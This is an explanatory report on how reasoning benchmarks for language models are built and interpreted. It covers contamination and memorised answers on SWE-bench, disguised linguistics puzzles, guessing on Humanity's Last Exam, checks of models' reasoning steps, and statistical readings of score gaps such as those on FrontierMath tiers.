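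The 820 problems are hard because they combine several kinds of thinking, but the facts involved are widely known or easy to find. Experts wrote the problems under rules that ban obscure facts, and each took about 11 hours of work. One is a version of the river-crossing puzzle with the wolf, goat and cabbage. It adds weights, including a 60 kg passenger and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift, so the textbook solution no longer works. In another, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 and wants to know which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States didn't have until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

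The letter shows that passing the test still requires some knowledge. A model that doesn't know when ZIP codes began has no reason to suspect the letter. But many people know the date or could look it up, and a model that knows it can still fail by answering the question as asked.

As on PetriBench, extra thinking raised scores even though it added no knowledge. Google's Gemma 4 31B had an ability of −0.85 with thinking switched off and 0.17 at a medium setting. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, that would raise its expected score from 30% to 54%. Across models, going from medium to high thinking raised ability by an average of 0.26 on logical problems and 0.22 on quantitative ones, but only by about 0.12 on world knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if the logical problems test reasoning and the knowledge problems test recall.

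A pilot study with people gives similar evidence. The 195 participants could use any tools, including AI models, so they could look up the facts. Their average ability was 0.13, far below the best model's 1.63. However, they had only about 15 minutes per problem, and many may have run out of time.

When a problem combines several kinds of thinking, failures are hard to diagnose. A model that fails the river puzzle may have mishandled the weights, lost track of who was on which bank or recited the textbook answer. Even the best model got full marks on only about 39% of the problems, so there are many failures to explain.

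### Whether expert reasoning can do without knowledge

One could object that reasoning and knowledge can't be separated in this way. *GIM* itself cites John Carroll's 1993 analysis of human ability tests, which indicates that real-life intellectual performance depends on how reasoning interacts with acquired knowledge.

One chemistry question from Humanity's Last Exam requires both specialist knowledge and reasoning. Heating a certain molecule sets off three reactions in a row, and the model has to name the type of each. For the first two, a chemist counts the electrons involved and applies a rule that links the count to the direction in which the ends of the molecule rotate. A test that removed all specialist knowledge would also remove this kind of reasoning, which is much of what people pay experts for.

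The objection is sound for claims about expertise, because a laboratory that wants a model to think like a chemist should test it on chemistry. The objection is weaker for claims about general reasoning, because the same reactions are a standard textbook example, and a chemist who remembers them doesn't need to count anything.

A benchmark maker could try to separate the two by giving every model the relevant facts, but this may not work completely. *SynthWorlds* (Gu et al., 2026) compared models' performance on the real world with performance on parallel invented worlds. The models did better when they could draw on what they had learned in training. Giving them ways to acquire the missing knowledge reduced this advantage but didn't eliminate it. Perhaps models reason better with facts they learned in training than with facts they have just read, which would partly support the objection.

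### Contamination and how to test for it

A benchmark is *contaminated* for a model if the model's training data included its questions or answers. Adversarial filtering gives some protection against this at first, because a filter model that has memorised an answer gets the item right and the filter removes it. The protection ends once the makers publish the test and later models train on it.

Researchers have several ways to look for contamination, each with a weakness:

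- They can prompt a model to reproduce details that the prompt doesn't contain. If it fails, a different prompt might still have worked.
- They can measure how much of an answer matches the published solution word for word. Short, standard solutions may match by chance.
- They can run the same item in separate sessions, as *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes, on the theory that a memorised answer comes out the same each time. An easy item with one obvious solution would too.
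- They can compare items from before and after the model's training. The newer ones may be harder, or may copy older material.
- They can disguise an item while keeping its solution the same. The disguise may add difficulty of its own.
- They can keep some items private and compare scores on the two parts.

Patel and colleagues chose the last method and will keep 205 of their 820 problems private. Models' abilities on the public and private parts had a correlation of 0.97. None of the problems were public when the models took the test, so the correlation shows only that the two parts are well matched. If a later model does much better on the public part, contamination will be a likely reason.

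### Language puzzles in disguise

In a linguistics olympiad, contestants see sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the rules and translate new sentences. A model that already knows the language can translate the new sentences without working out the rules. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "knowledge" and uses "memorisation" only for cases where a model has seen the puzzle itself.

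LingOly-TOO disguises 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom's linguistics olympiad by swapping letters. Random swaps could have made the puzzles unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, and a swap that broke up these pairs would hide the pattern. Specialists therefore wrote rules for each puzzle that preserve such patterns. Each puzzle got up to six disguised versions, and two medallists from the international olympiad confirmed that a sample could still be solved by the same steps.

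The best scores fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the disguised ones. The strange new spellings could explain part of the drop. To measure their effect, Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a disguised version. People scored 5.7 percentage points lower on the disguised versions. On the same puzzles, models scored 8.6 points lower on average, but reasoning models scored only 5.8 points lower, about the same as people. So on easy puzzles, the reasoning models seem to have gained little from knowing the languages.

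Knowledge mattered more on hard puzzles. At the two highest difficulty levels, disguising the puzzles lowered scores significantly more for languages with more speakers, which would be surprising if strange spelling were the only cause. The average drop was 59 points on both a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still scored 8% on the originals, against 2% on the disguised versions. It translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh without any examples.

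Memorised answers can't explain the whole drop, because the drop was about as large on five puzzles from 2025 that nobody had yet published online. The models had apparently learned the languages as well as the puzzles.

Still, disguising the questions lowered the top score by only about a fifth, and scores on the disguised questions rose sharply with reasoning effort. Claude 3.7 scored 44% with thinking and 30% without it, and o3-mini scored 31% at high effort and 13% at low effort. These models are old, but the results show that a test can depend a good deal on knowledge and still measure reasoning.

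Khouja and colleagues also scored each model on the version of each puzzle it did worst on, and GPT-5's score fell from 48% to 29%. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. Some of the fall would occur anyway, because the worst of several attempts is lower than the average even when the versions are equally hard.

### Remembered fixes in a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The original fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

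OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the bug report didn't require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Passing a broken item, like matching a wrong answer key, can be a sign that a model has memorised the answer. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce one fix from the task's ID alone, including the line numbers.

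Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a broader estimate in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They showed models each bug report a piece at a time, and experts looked for correct details that the model had not yet seen. Each model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it gave details of the actual fix or the tests. The first figure includes cases where the model only named the right file, which might reflect familiarity with similar code rather than recall. In an earlier study that *Cross-Context Verification* cites, models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on outside code.

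Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, changing the order of the code and rewriting the parts near the bug. They checked that the program still behaved the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |
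| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |

Gemini's scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, so its drop isn't comparable with the others. Each model kept between 75% and 92% of its success rate on the disguised tasks. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the bug reports had almost no effect.

The renaming may have made the tasks harder as well as blocking memory. For example, it turned `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, a misleading name that would also be unhelpful to a programmer who had never seen the project. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them, about 19 tasks, with or without the disguise. If the disguise had lowered its score by the same proportion as on the older tasks, it would have solved four or five fewer. The result is reassuring, but a modest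 effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

Memory is a particular problem for capability-gated benchmarks because strong models may remember more. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build whole programs from a specification and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each program also appeared in the original code. The share was above half on 30 of 186 tasks for Claude Fable 5, on 25 for Claude Opus 5, and on none for any of eight other models. Recall could therefore separate strong models from weak ones on this benchmark, as it does on the mineral quiz.

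New items reduce memorisation but do not eliminate it. *BenchChecker* (2026) found strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of the projects in one coding benchmark, although all of them were created after the models' reported training cutoffs. One new project was a collection of older teaching material, some of it online since 2018. Developers can also remove suspect items afterwards. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens several coding benchmarks for problems that its models seem to have memorised and excludes those problems from its headline scores.

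### Scoring below chance on Humanity's Last Exam

About 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice with at least five options. Random guessing on these questions should therefore earn up to 4.8 points out of 100 (20% of 24), and GPT-4o scored 2.7 overall.

The filter can make a model do worse than chance. The organisers kept a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered it correctly. If six models guess at random among five options, the chance that none of them is right is $0.8^6$, or about 26%, and the chance that exactly one is right is $6 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^5$, or about 39%. The filter therefore keeps about 66% of the multiple-choice questions. Each model scores 10% on those instead of 20%, which is worth 2.4 points on the whole exam.

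If the models guessed independently on a second run, their score would return to 4.8 points. But a model often picks the same tempting wrong option again, which lowers its score. GPT-4o, one of the filter models, scored 2.7 points, which is close to what we would expect from this explanation, although that score also includes some correct answers to other questions. The organisers warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

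Guessing matters much less for strong models. If a model can solve a share $k$ of five-option questions and guesses on the rest, its score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{5}$$

A model that can solve 10% of the questions scores 28%, and nearly two thirds of its correct answers are lucky. One that can solve 75% scores 80%, and about one in 16 of its correct answers is lucky.

### Checking the reasoning behind correct answers

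*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models are right for bad reasons, using 1,200 generated yes-or-no questions about the timing of events. For example, if A ends before B starts, and B ends before C starts, then A comes before C. The easiest questions have three events and two facts, and the hardest 16 events and about 60 facts. The models had to list their steps in a fixed form, and a program checked each step against the facts.

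The table gives averages over all six difficulty levels. Its last column shows the share of correct answers that came with at least one faulty step. The Qwen and Llama models are small and were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct with valid steps | Faulty share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 35.2% | 17.4% | 50% |
| Llama 8B | 52.8% | 29.1% | 45% |
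| Qwen 14B | 69.1% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Qwen 32B | 71.4% | 45.4% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 58.8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.3% | 80.5% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.0% | 79.8% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.9% | 83.0% | 14% |

Zhou, Wang and colleagues report correct answers with faulty reasoning as a share of all answers. Their share of correct answers is more useful for judging whether a pass is evidence of reasoning. Qwen 14B is the worst by the first measure, at 28%, and Qwen 7B looks better, at 18%. But Qwen 7B gets so few questions right that half of its correct answers have faulty reasoning.

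The strongest models' passes were thus the most trustworthy, which is good evidence for capability-gated benchmarks because people use them mainly to interpret what strong models can do. Lucky answers also didn't create the gap between strong and weak models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Qwen 14B by 28 points on correct answers and by 42 points on correct answers with valid steps, so counting answers alone understated the gap.

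The check is strict and probably overstates how much of the reasoning was bad. If the facts leave two relations open between A and B, a step that names only one of them counts as faulty. A single faulty step invalidates the whole list, even if the answer doesn't depend on that step. The check can also miss bad reasoning, because the models wrote their lists after a separate stage of thinking, and a valid list doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

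Strong models were also less reliable on the hardest questions, the kind a gated benchmark contains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a correct answer with a faulty step on 3.5% of the easiest questions and 22% of the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 did so on only 2% of the hardest, but it reached its length limit on 74 of those 200 questions without giving a usable answer.

Checking steps wouldn't expose a model that had memorised a sound argument along with its answer, so it works best on freshly generated problems like these, where memorisation helps little. Lucky answers could also be reduced with less work by changing the timing questions, which draw on 13 possible relations between two events. Asking which relation holds, instead of whether a particular one does, would cut the chance of a lucky guess from one in two to one in 13.

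## How to read the gap between levels and between models

People mostly read benchmark scores by comparing them. They note that one model beats another by 20 points, or that a model scores 30 points lower on the Hard items than on the Easy ones. A *level gap* is a difference in scores between two difficulty levels, or between two models at one level. Its size depends on the items as well as the models, so it can mislead even if every item is sound and every correct answer comes from good reasoning.

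### Why points are not equal units

In the simple item response formula, a model's chance of passing an item depends on its ability $\theta$ minus the item's difficulty $b$. The table compares two models that are one unit of ability apart.

| Items | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy ($b = -4$) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1 point |
| Medium ($b = 0$) | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
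| Very hard ($b = 4$) | 1.8% | 4.7% | 3 points |

On the very hard items, the stronger model leads by 3 points and passes 2.6 times as many items. Both figures are accurate, so someone could play down the lead by reporting only the first or play it up by reporting only the second.

Log odds, which Hu and Frank used to compare small and large models, solve this problem when all the items are about equally hard, and the gap in log odds is exactly 1 in all three rows. They help much less when a test mixes items of very different difficulty. If half the items were the very easy ones and half the very hard ones, the two models would score 50% and 52%, a gap of only 0.08 in log odds. The stronger model is as far ahead as before, but the test has no medium items, where its lead in percentage points would be largest.

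A single model's drop from one level to the next is just as hard to read. The NOLLI puzzles are a convenient example, because the scores that Choi and colleagues aimed for with Gemini 3 Flash are evenly spaced in log odds. Suppose one model is three units stronger than Gemini 3 Flash and another is three units weaker. The formula predicts these scores:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Drop from Easy to Hard |
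|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units stronger | 98% | 95% | 87% | 11 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50 points |
| Three units weaker | 13% | 5% | 2% | 11 points |

A small drop in score therefore doesn't show that a model copes well with added difficulty, because the test may be too easy or too hard for it.

### Scores near zero

Humanity's Last Exam warns against reading much into small changes in scores near zero, partly because models can guess some answers correctly. Guessing can't explain the scores on FrontierMath Erdős, where a program checks every proof, but comparisons between low scores are still weak. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems and four other models solved none. If all five models were equally good and the two successes fell at random among their 340 attempts, both would go to the same model about 20% of the time. A model that solved 4% of such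 problems on average would still solve none of the 68 about 6% of the time. Astra's two proofs are real results on problems that mathematicians care about, but the gap of 3 percentage points is weak evidence that Astra is better at mathematics than the other four models.

Some items are also linked. Three conjectures are about how many colours it takes to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each conjecture proposes one of these values. Proving one disproves the other two, so a single discovery could add 4.4 points, more than Astra's whole score. Another seven problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Settling all seven would add 10 points, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that one new insight might do it, though they would find that surprising.

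A zero is also a poor measure of how far a model was from passing. On this benchmark, a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, sometimes because Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument relies on. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

When a system scores zero, experts can still learn something about its ability by reading its solutions. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026 and had thirty experts grade the solutions. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. The experts found major errors in all its solutions and judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That puts the system at least ten months behind the leaders.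 Measuring the gap in months is useful here because, unlike a gap in points, it doesn't shrink when the problems are too hard for the weaker system.

At the top of the same test, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. If their results differed on only two problems, chance alone would favor the same system on both half the time. ProofCouncil itself runs on Astra, and its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. So even if the gap is real, it comes from using more computing and a better procedure with the same model.

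### Benchmarks as spreads of difficulty

The test with only very easy and very hard items is an extreme case of a general problem, which Sun and colleagues describe mathematically. They place each item on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. If $\Delta(z)$ is one model's lead over another on items of difficulty $z$, the lead on a benchmark with $n$ items is the average

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta(z_i)$$

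The size of the lead therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of difficulties. Suppose two models do equally well on the easier half of the scale and one leads by 20 points on the harder half. The gap is 2 points on a benchmark with 90% of its items in the easier half, and 18 points on one with only 10% there. Sun and colleagues call it *measure mismatch* when a benchmark's mix of difficulties differs from the mix its users care about.

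They measure the mismatch by how far, on average, the items would have to move along the scale to match the desired mix. By their first theorem, the lead on the benchmark and the lead on the desired mix differ by at most this distance multiplied by $L$, the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. For example, if a lead grows steadily from zero on the easiest items to 50 points on the hardest, $L$ is 0.5, and the lead on an even spread of items is 25 points. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is 0.164 away from an even spread, so the lead measured on it could be off by up to 8 points. If the lead on the desired mix is larger than the possible error, the benchmark still ranks the two models correctly.

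In practice, finding $L$ requires measuring the lead at many difficulties, and those measurements make the theorem mostly unnecessary. The order can reverse only if each model is better than the other at something, such as one at logic and the other at reading tables. Sun and colleagues' estimates leave this out because they fit difficulties with the simple item response formula, under which the more able model has the better chance on every item. Under that formula, a lopsided mix of items can shrink or stretch a lead but can never reverse it.

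Users often have no particular mix of difficulties in mind, and Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread for them. They prove that only an even spread preserves the average lead in the worst case, when nobody knows at which difficulties the lead occurs. This is a reasonable default, but whether a spread is even depends on the scale. Items spaced evenly in log odds would generally not be spaced evenly in the hours a specialist needs to solve them, and the theorem doesn't determine which scale to use.

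Their other concern is *coverage gaps*, stretches of the difficulty scale that contain no items. If a model improves only on problems with difficulties between 0.35 and 0.45, and a benchmark has no items there, its score won't change however often the test is repeated. The theorem on this shows that a test can miss an improvement confined to a range narrower than its largest gap, but enough repeated runs will detect any improvement that covers a wider range. The worst case is rather artificial, because it requires a model to improve only inside the gap. Real improvements probably extend to items on either side.

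Sun and colleagues measured both problems in 25 benchmarks. They ran 12 models of very different sizes on 21 of them and used published results for the other four, which test agents. Ten benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread, and eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
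|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

The five largest gaps in AIME 2024 cover half of the scale, mostly because the benchmark has so few items. If 30 items fell at random between the easiest and the hardest, the largest gap would average about 0.14. For a benchmark the size of HumanEval, the figure is about 0.035, so HumanEval's gap of 0.165 points to a real hole in its coverage. Sun and colleagues answer that a gap leaves a hole in coverage whatever caused it, which is fair. Developers who follow a model's training with a 30-item test are likely to miss some of its progress.

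These measures don't show how hard a benchmark is. Each benchmark's scale runs from 0 for its easiest item to 1 for its hardest, so a gated benchmark could have an even spread and still have no items that a weak model can pass.

Sun and colleagues also propose filling the gaps by having a language model rewrite existing items until their estimated difficulty $b$ falls inside one. People then review the results. Adding three such items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. However, the method targets only $b$, so a rewritten item could reach the target by requiring a cleverer inference or by adding a long, tedious calculation.

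### Whether harder tiers are harder for models

Benchmark makers who set levels by human standards are predicting that models will also do worse on the higher levels. But The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch AI found Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 of the corrected edition of FrontierMath and 88% on Tier 4, which was supposed to have the hardest problems.

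The uncertainty is large. Leaving out the public samples, Tiers 1–3 have 285 problems, and Tier 4 has 41, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the problems are a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ problems is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives about 2 points for Tiers 1–3 and 5 points for Tier 4. The scores differ by 1 point, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Tier 4 could still be moderately harder for Fable 5, with a true score about 10 points lower than on Tiers 1–3, but a much bigger drop is unlikely.

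In an older result on the uncorrected edition, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 12 points lower on Tier 4 than on Tiers 1–3, as expected. That drop is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it doesn't establish the tiers' order of difficulty either. Epoch AI also split Tier 4 into 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 20 that it didn't. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, and Epoch did not consider the difference statistically significant. Since chance could explain a 30-point gap within one tier, a gap of a few points between tiers means very little.

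Newer models have solved nearly all of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the scores below. The last two columns give each score as an approximate number of problems and as log odds.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved, out of 41 | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 1.0 |

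Astra leads Fable 5 by 10 points, and Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 15. In log odds, Astra's lead is the larger of the two, at 1.7 compared with 1.0. But if Astra had missed one more problem, its lead would also have been 1.0. So although Astra did better on these 41 problems, the size of its lead on another 41 is much less certain.

According to 量子位's Chinese report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), every Tier 4 problem has now been solved at least once by some model, and Epoch AI considers the tier saturated. This milestone combines all attempts by all models, so it is easier to reach than a score of 100% in one run.

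The same report helps explain why the tiers might not be in order of difficulty for models. Most people who write Tier 4 problems are professors or postdoctoral researchers. Each spends a few weeks on a small research project, then turns the result into a question whose answer a program can check. For a person, much of the difficulty is in the research, but the program checks only the answer, which a model can sometimes reach by computing small cases and spotting a pattern. When models solved their first three Tier 4 problems, they made correct assumptions without properly justifying them. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem that models solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to the intended one. Pantone's account is good evidence that Astra reasoned its way through that problem, and the 97.6% could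 not have provided that evidence.

The order could also have changed when Epoch corrected the benchmark, because it removed a much larger share of the problems from Tier 4 than from the other tiers. If the removed problems were among the hardest, Tier 4 became easier.

Problems that people rate as harder are sometimes harder for models too. Epoch AI combined two sets of human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics. Publicly available models solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, but had not saturated those rated 6 and 7, where GPT-5 scored a little over 67%. Competition problems mostly stay within school mathematics, so the harder ones mainly require more ingenuity. FrontierMath's higher tiers also require a person to have studied more mathematics, which probably adds little difficulty for a model trained on most of the literature. Kordi and colleagues found only weak correlations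 between human and model difficulty, which suggests that FrontierMath is the more typical case.

A benchmark maker can check the order of the levels by running many models that weren't used to set it and counting how many do worse on the higher levels, as Choi and colleagues did for NOLLI. Without that check, "Tier 4" describes how hard the problems are for people. A high score on it still shows that a model can answer questions that take specialists days, but a model that moves from Tier 3 to Tier 4 has not necessarily become better at reasoning.

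### Sudden jumps

Gaps between successive models sometimes look like leaps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small language models and appeared in larger ones, often abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring had created many of these leaps.

Schaeffer and colleagues start their argument from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer, gets each digit right with probability $p$ and earns nothing unless all five are right. Its score is $p^5$. As $p$ rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The score would rise steadily if each correct digit earned credit. When they rescored arithmetic answers from models of the GPT-3 family with a measure that gave partial credit, most of the abruptness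 disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the reported leaps on the BIG-Bench tasks occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They produced leaps in image models on purpose by choosing harsh scoring rules.

Wei replied that people often need an exact answer. Four correct digits out of five are not much use to someone who asks for a sum. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported leaps that remained even under smooth scoring rules, which give partial credit. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold. Schaeffer and others also showed that year that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict in advance because a model's choice depends on how probable it finds the few wrong options, as well as the right one.

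The debate was about models that are now very old, but the argument still applies to gaps between strong models. In Humanity's First Exam, for example, the top five models were within about 2 points of each other on single answers but 12 points apart on the score that requires 16 correct answers in a row. The 12-point gap is a good measure of how much the models differ in reliability, but it overstates how much they differ on any single question.

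FrontierMath also uses all-or-nothing scoring. Its best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, a rise of 6.6 units in log odds over 14 months. If progress had been steady in log odds, the score would have taken about four months to reach 25%, less than five more to reach 75%, and more than five after that to reach 97.6%. It would have crossed the middle half of the scale in a third of the time without any sudden gain in ability.

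Anthropic's models, though, improved on Tier 4 faster than steady progress would explain. According to The Decoder's article, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. By the summer, Fable 5 was at 88%, a gain of about four units in roughly half a year. Epoch corrected faulty problems in between, but even if a third of the old problems had been impossible to pass, that would account for only about half a unit. We can't tell from the scores whether the models became better at reasoning, learned more mathematics or became more reliable over long calculations.

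### When one test measures different things

A gap in log odds still assumes that a test measures the same thing in every model. Psychologists call this assumption *measurement invariance*. It holds if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of passing each item, whatever group they belong to:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \theta, \text{group}) = P(\text{pass} \mid \theta)$$

A benchmark could easily break this assumption. The table shows five invented models on a test where a model passes an item only if it reasons well and follows a strict answer format.

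| Model | Follows the format | Reasons correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| D | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| E | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The 42 points between A and C come entirely from following the format, while most of the 41 points between C and E come from reasoning. The gap between A and E therefore combines the two, although on a chart the scores would look like a single ability rising steadily. Someone who had confirmed that the test measures reasoning in D and E would be wrong to assume that it also does so in A and B.

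The usual way to look for this is to test for *differential item functioning*, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Suppose a benchmark has 50 items with one-word answers and 50 that require a strict format. A researcher picks out models that pass half of the one-word items. Among these, the models with extra training in following instructions also pass half of the strict items, while the models without it pass only a quarter. The odds of passing a strict item are 1 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 3 in the second, a threefold difference. Because both groups do equally well on the one-word items, something other than the shared ability must be lowering the second group's score on the strict items, most likely the format.

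This method cannot detect the effect of a strict format if every item in a gated benchmark requires it. No item stands out from the rest, so poor format-following looks like low ability. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to change the format and see which models improve, as in the experiments on the demand gap.

The comparison also needs models from both groups with the same ability. Makers of gated benchmarks choose items on which weak and strong models get very different scores, so there are hardly any models to match. Changing the effort setting can help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 31.3% on PetriBench's Hard level at medium effort, and a weaker model at its highest effort might score about the same. If the two runs passed mostly the same puzzles, the score would probably mean much the same thing for both models. If one passed the small puzzles with tricky rules and the other passed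 the large ones with simple rules, the models would have different abilities despite their equal scores.

Existing results give some reason to doubt invariance. Sun and colleagues measured how often a model had a higher pass rate on a harder item than on an easier one, which should seldom happen if items have the same order of difficulty for every model. It happened in 6% of comparisons on ZebraLogic and in 29% on a BIG-Bench Hard task about ordering five objects. The second figure is less worrying than it looks, because puzzles of the same size are often almost equally hard and chance can easily reverse their order. Sun and colleagues also found that the simplest item response formula described 21 of the 25 benchmarks better than one in which items differ in discrimination. But they had only 12 models for most of the benchmarks, so they had little chance of finding an item that works differently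 for one group of models.

Two gated benchmarks rank the same models in opposite orders, which raises a stronger doubt. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 10 points on FrontierMath Tier 4 in OpenAI's table but trails it by 8 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 57.2% to 65.0%. On a test of 2,500 questions, an 8-point gap is well outside the range of chance, although the two companies' tools may differ. People cite both benchmarks as evidence of reasoning, but if both measured a single ability in the same way, the better model should lead on both. The Tier 4 lead is uncertain enough that it might vanish on new problems, but even a tie there and an 8-point deficit on the other test would be hard to explain by a single ability.

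### Which readings of a gap hold up

Some conclusions about a gap need more evidence than others. The table lists claims from least to most ambitious.

| Reading | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A did better than model B on these items | Correct answer keys and the same conditions for both models |
| A would also do better on new items of this kind | A gap well above its standard error, unlinked items, and no filtering against either model or its relatives |
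| The higher level is harder for models | Lower scores on it for most models, including models that had no part in setting the levels |
| A's lead over B grows with difficulty | A growing gap in log odds, with enough items at each level and neither model near 0% or 100% |
| An ability appeared suddenly | A jump that remains under partial credit, with several models or training stages on either side of it |
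| A reasons better than B | All the evidence for the second reading, signs that the items work the same way for both models, and experiments that rule out side demands, length, knowledge and memorised answers |

The table omits ratios between scores because they depend on how hard the items are. A model that scores 80% is not twice as good at reasoning as one that scores 40%. The same two models could score 96% and 80% on easier items, or 20% and 4% on harder ones. Ratios do make sense for quantities we can count, such as errors per step.

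Claude Fable 5's two FrontierMath scores suggest that it can answer most questions in both the lower tiers and Tier 4. They don't show that it does as well on research mathematics as on the lower tiers, because Tier 4 has too few problems to rule out a moderate drop. Even with ten times as many problems, Epoch would need to know how often the model derived its answers rather than finding them by a shortcut.

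## What the scores predict outside the test

A benchmark that measures reasoning should predict how well models do on other tasks that require reasoning. This is easiest to check against other benchmarks, because most models have been tested on many of them. Achievements such as a proof that mathematicians wanted, or a report that an employer would accept, are harder to compare but more informative.

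### Agreement with the right tests

*Convergent evidence* for a test is agreement with other measures of the same construct. *Discriminant evidence* is the lack of a close relation to measures of other things. For example, a new vocabulary test should rank children much as older vocabulary tests do, but its scores shouldn't closely track how fast the children run.

In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, scores on even a good vocabulary test would correlate with running speed, because older children know more words and run faster. A researcher would have to compare children of the same age to get useful discriminant evidence. Language models pose a similar problem because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything.

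The correlation of 0.94 between PetriBench and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is convergent evidence, and it is a little weaker than it sounds. For a ranking of $n$ models without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. With 28 configurations and $\rho = 0.94$, the squared differences add up to about 219, so a typical configuration is about three places higher or lower in one ranking than in the other. The two rankings agree on which models are strong and which are weak, but they could easily disagree about the top five. PetriBench's results also cover only 21 different models, so the 28 configurations must include some models at several effort settings. More effort tends to raise a model's score on many tests, which adds to the agreement.

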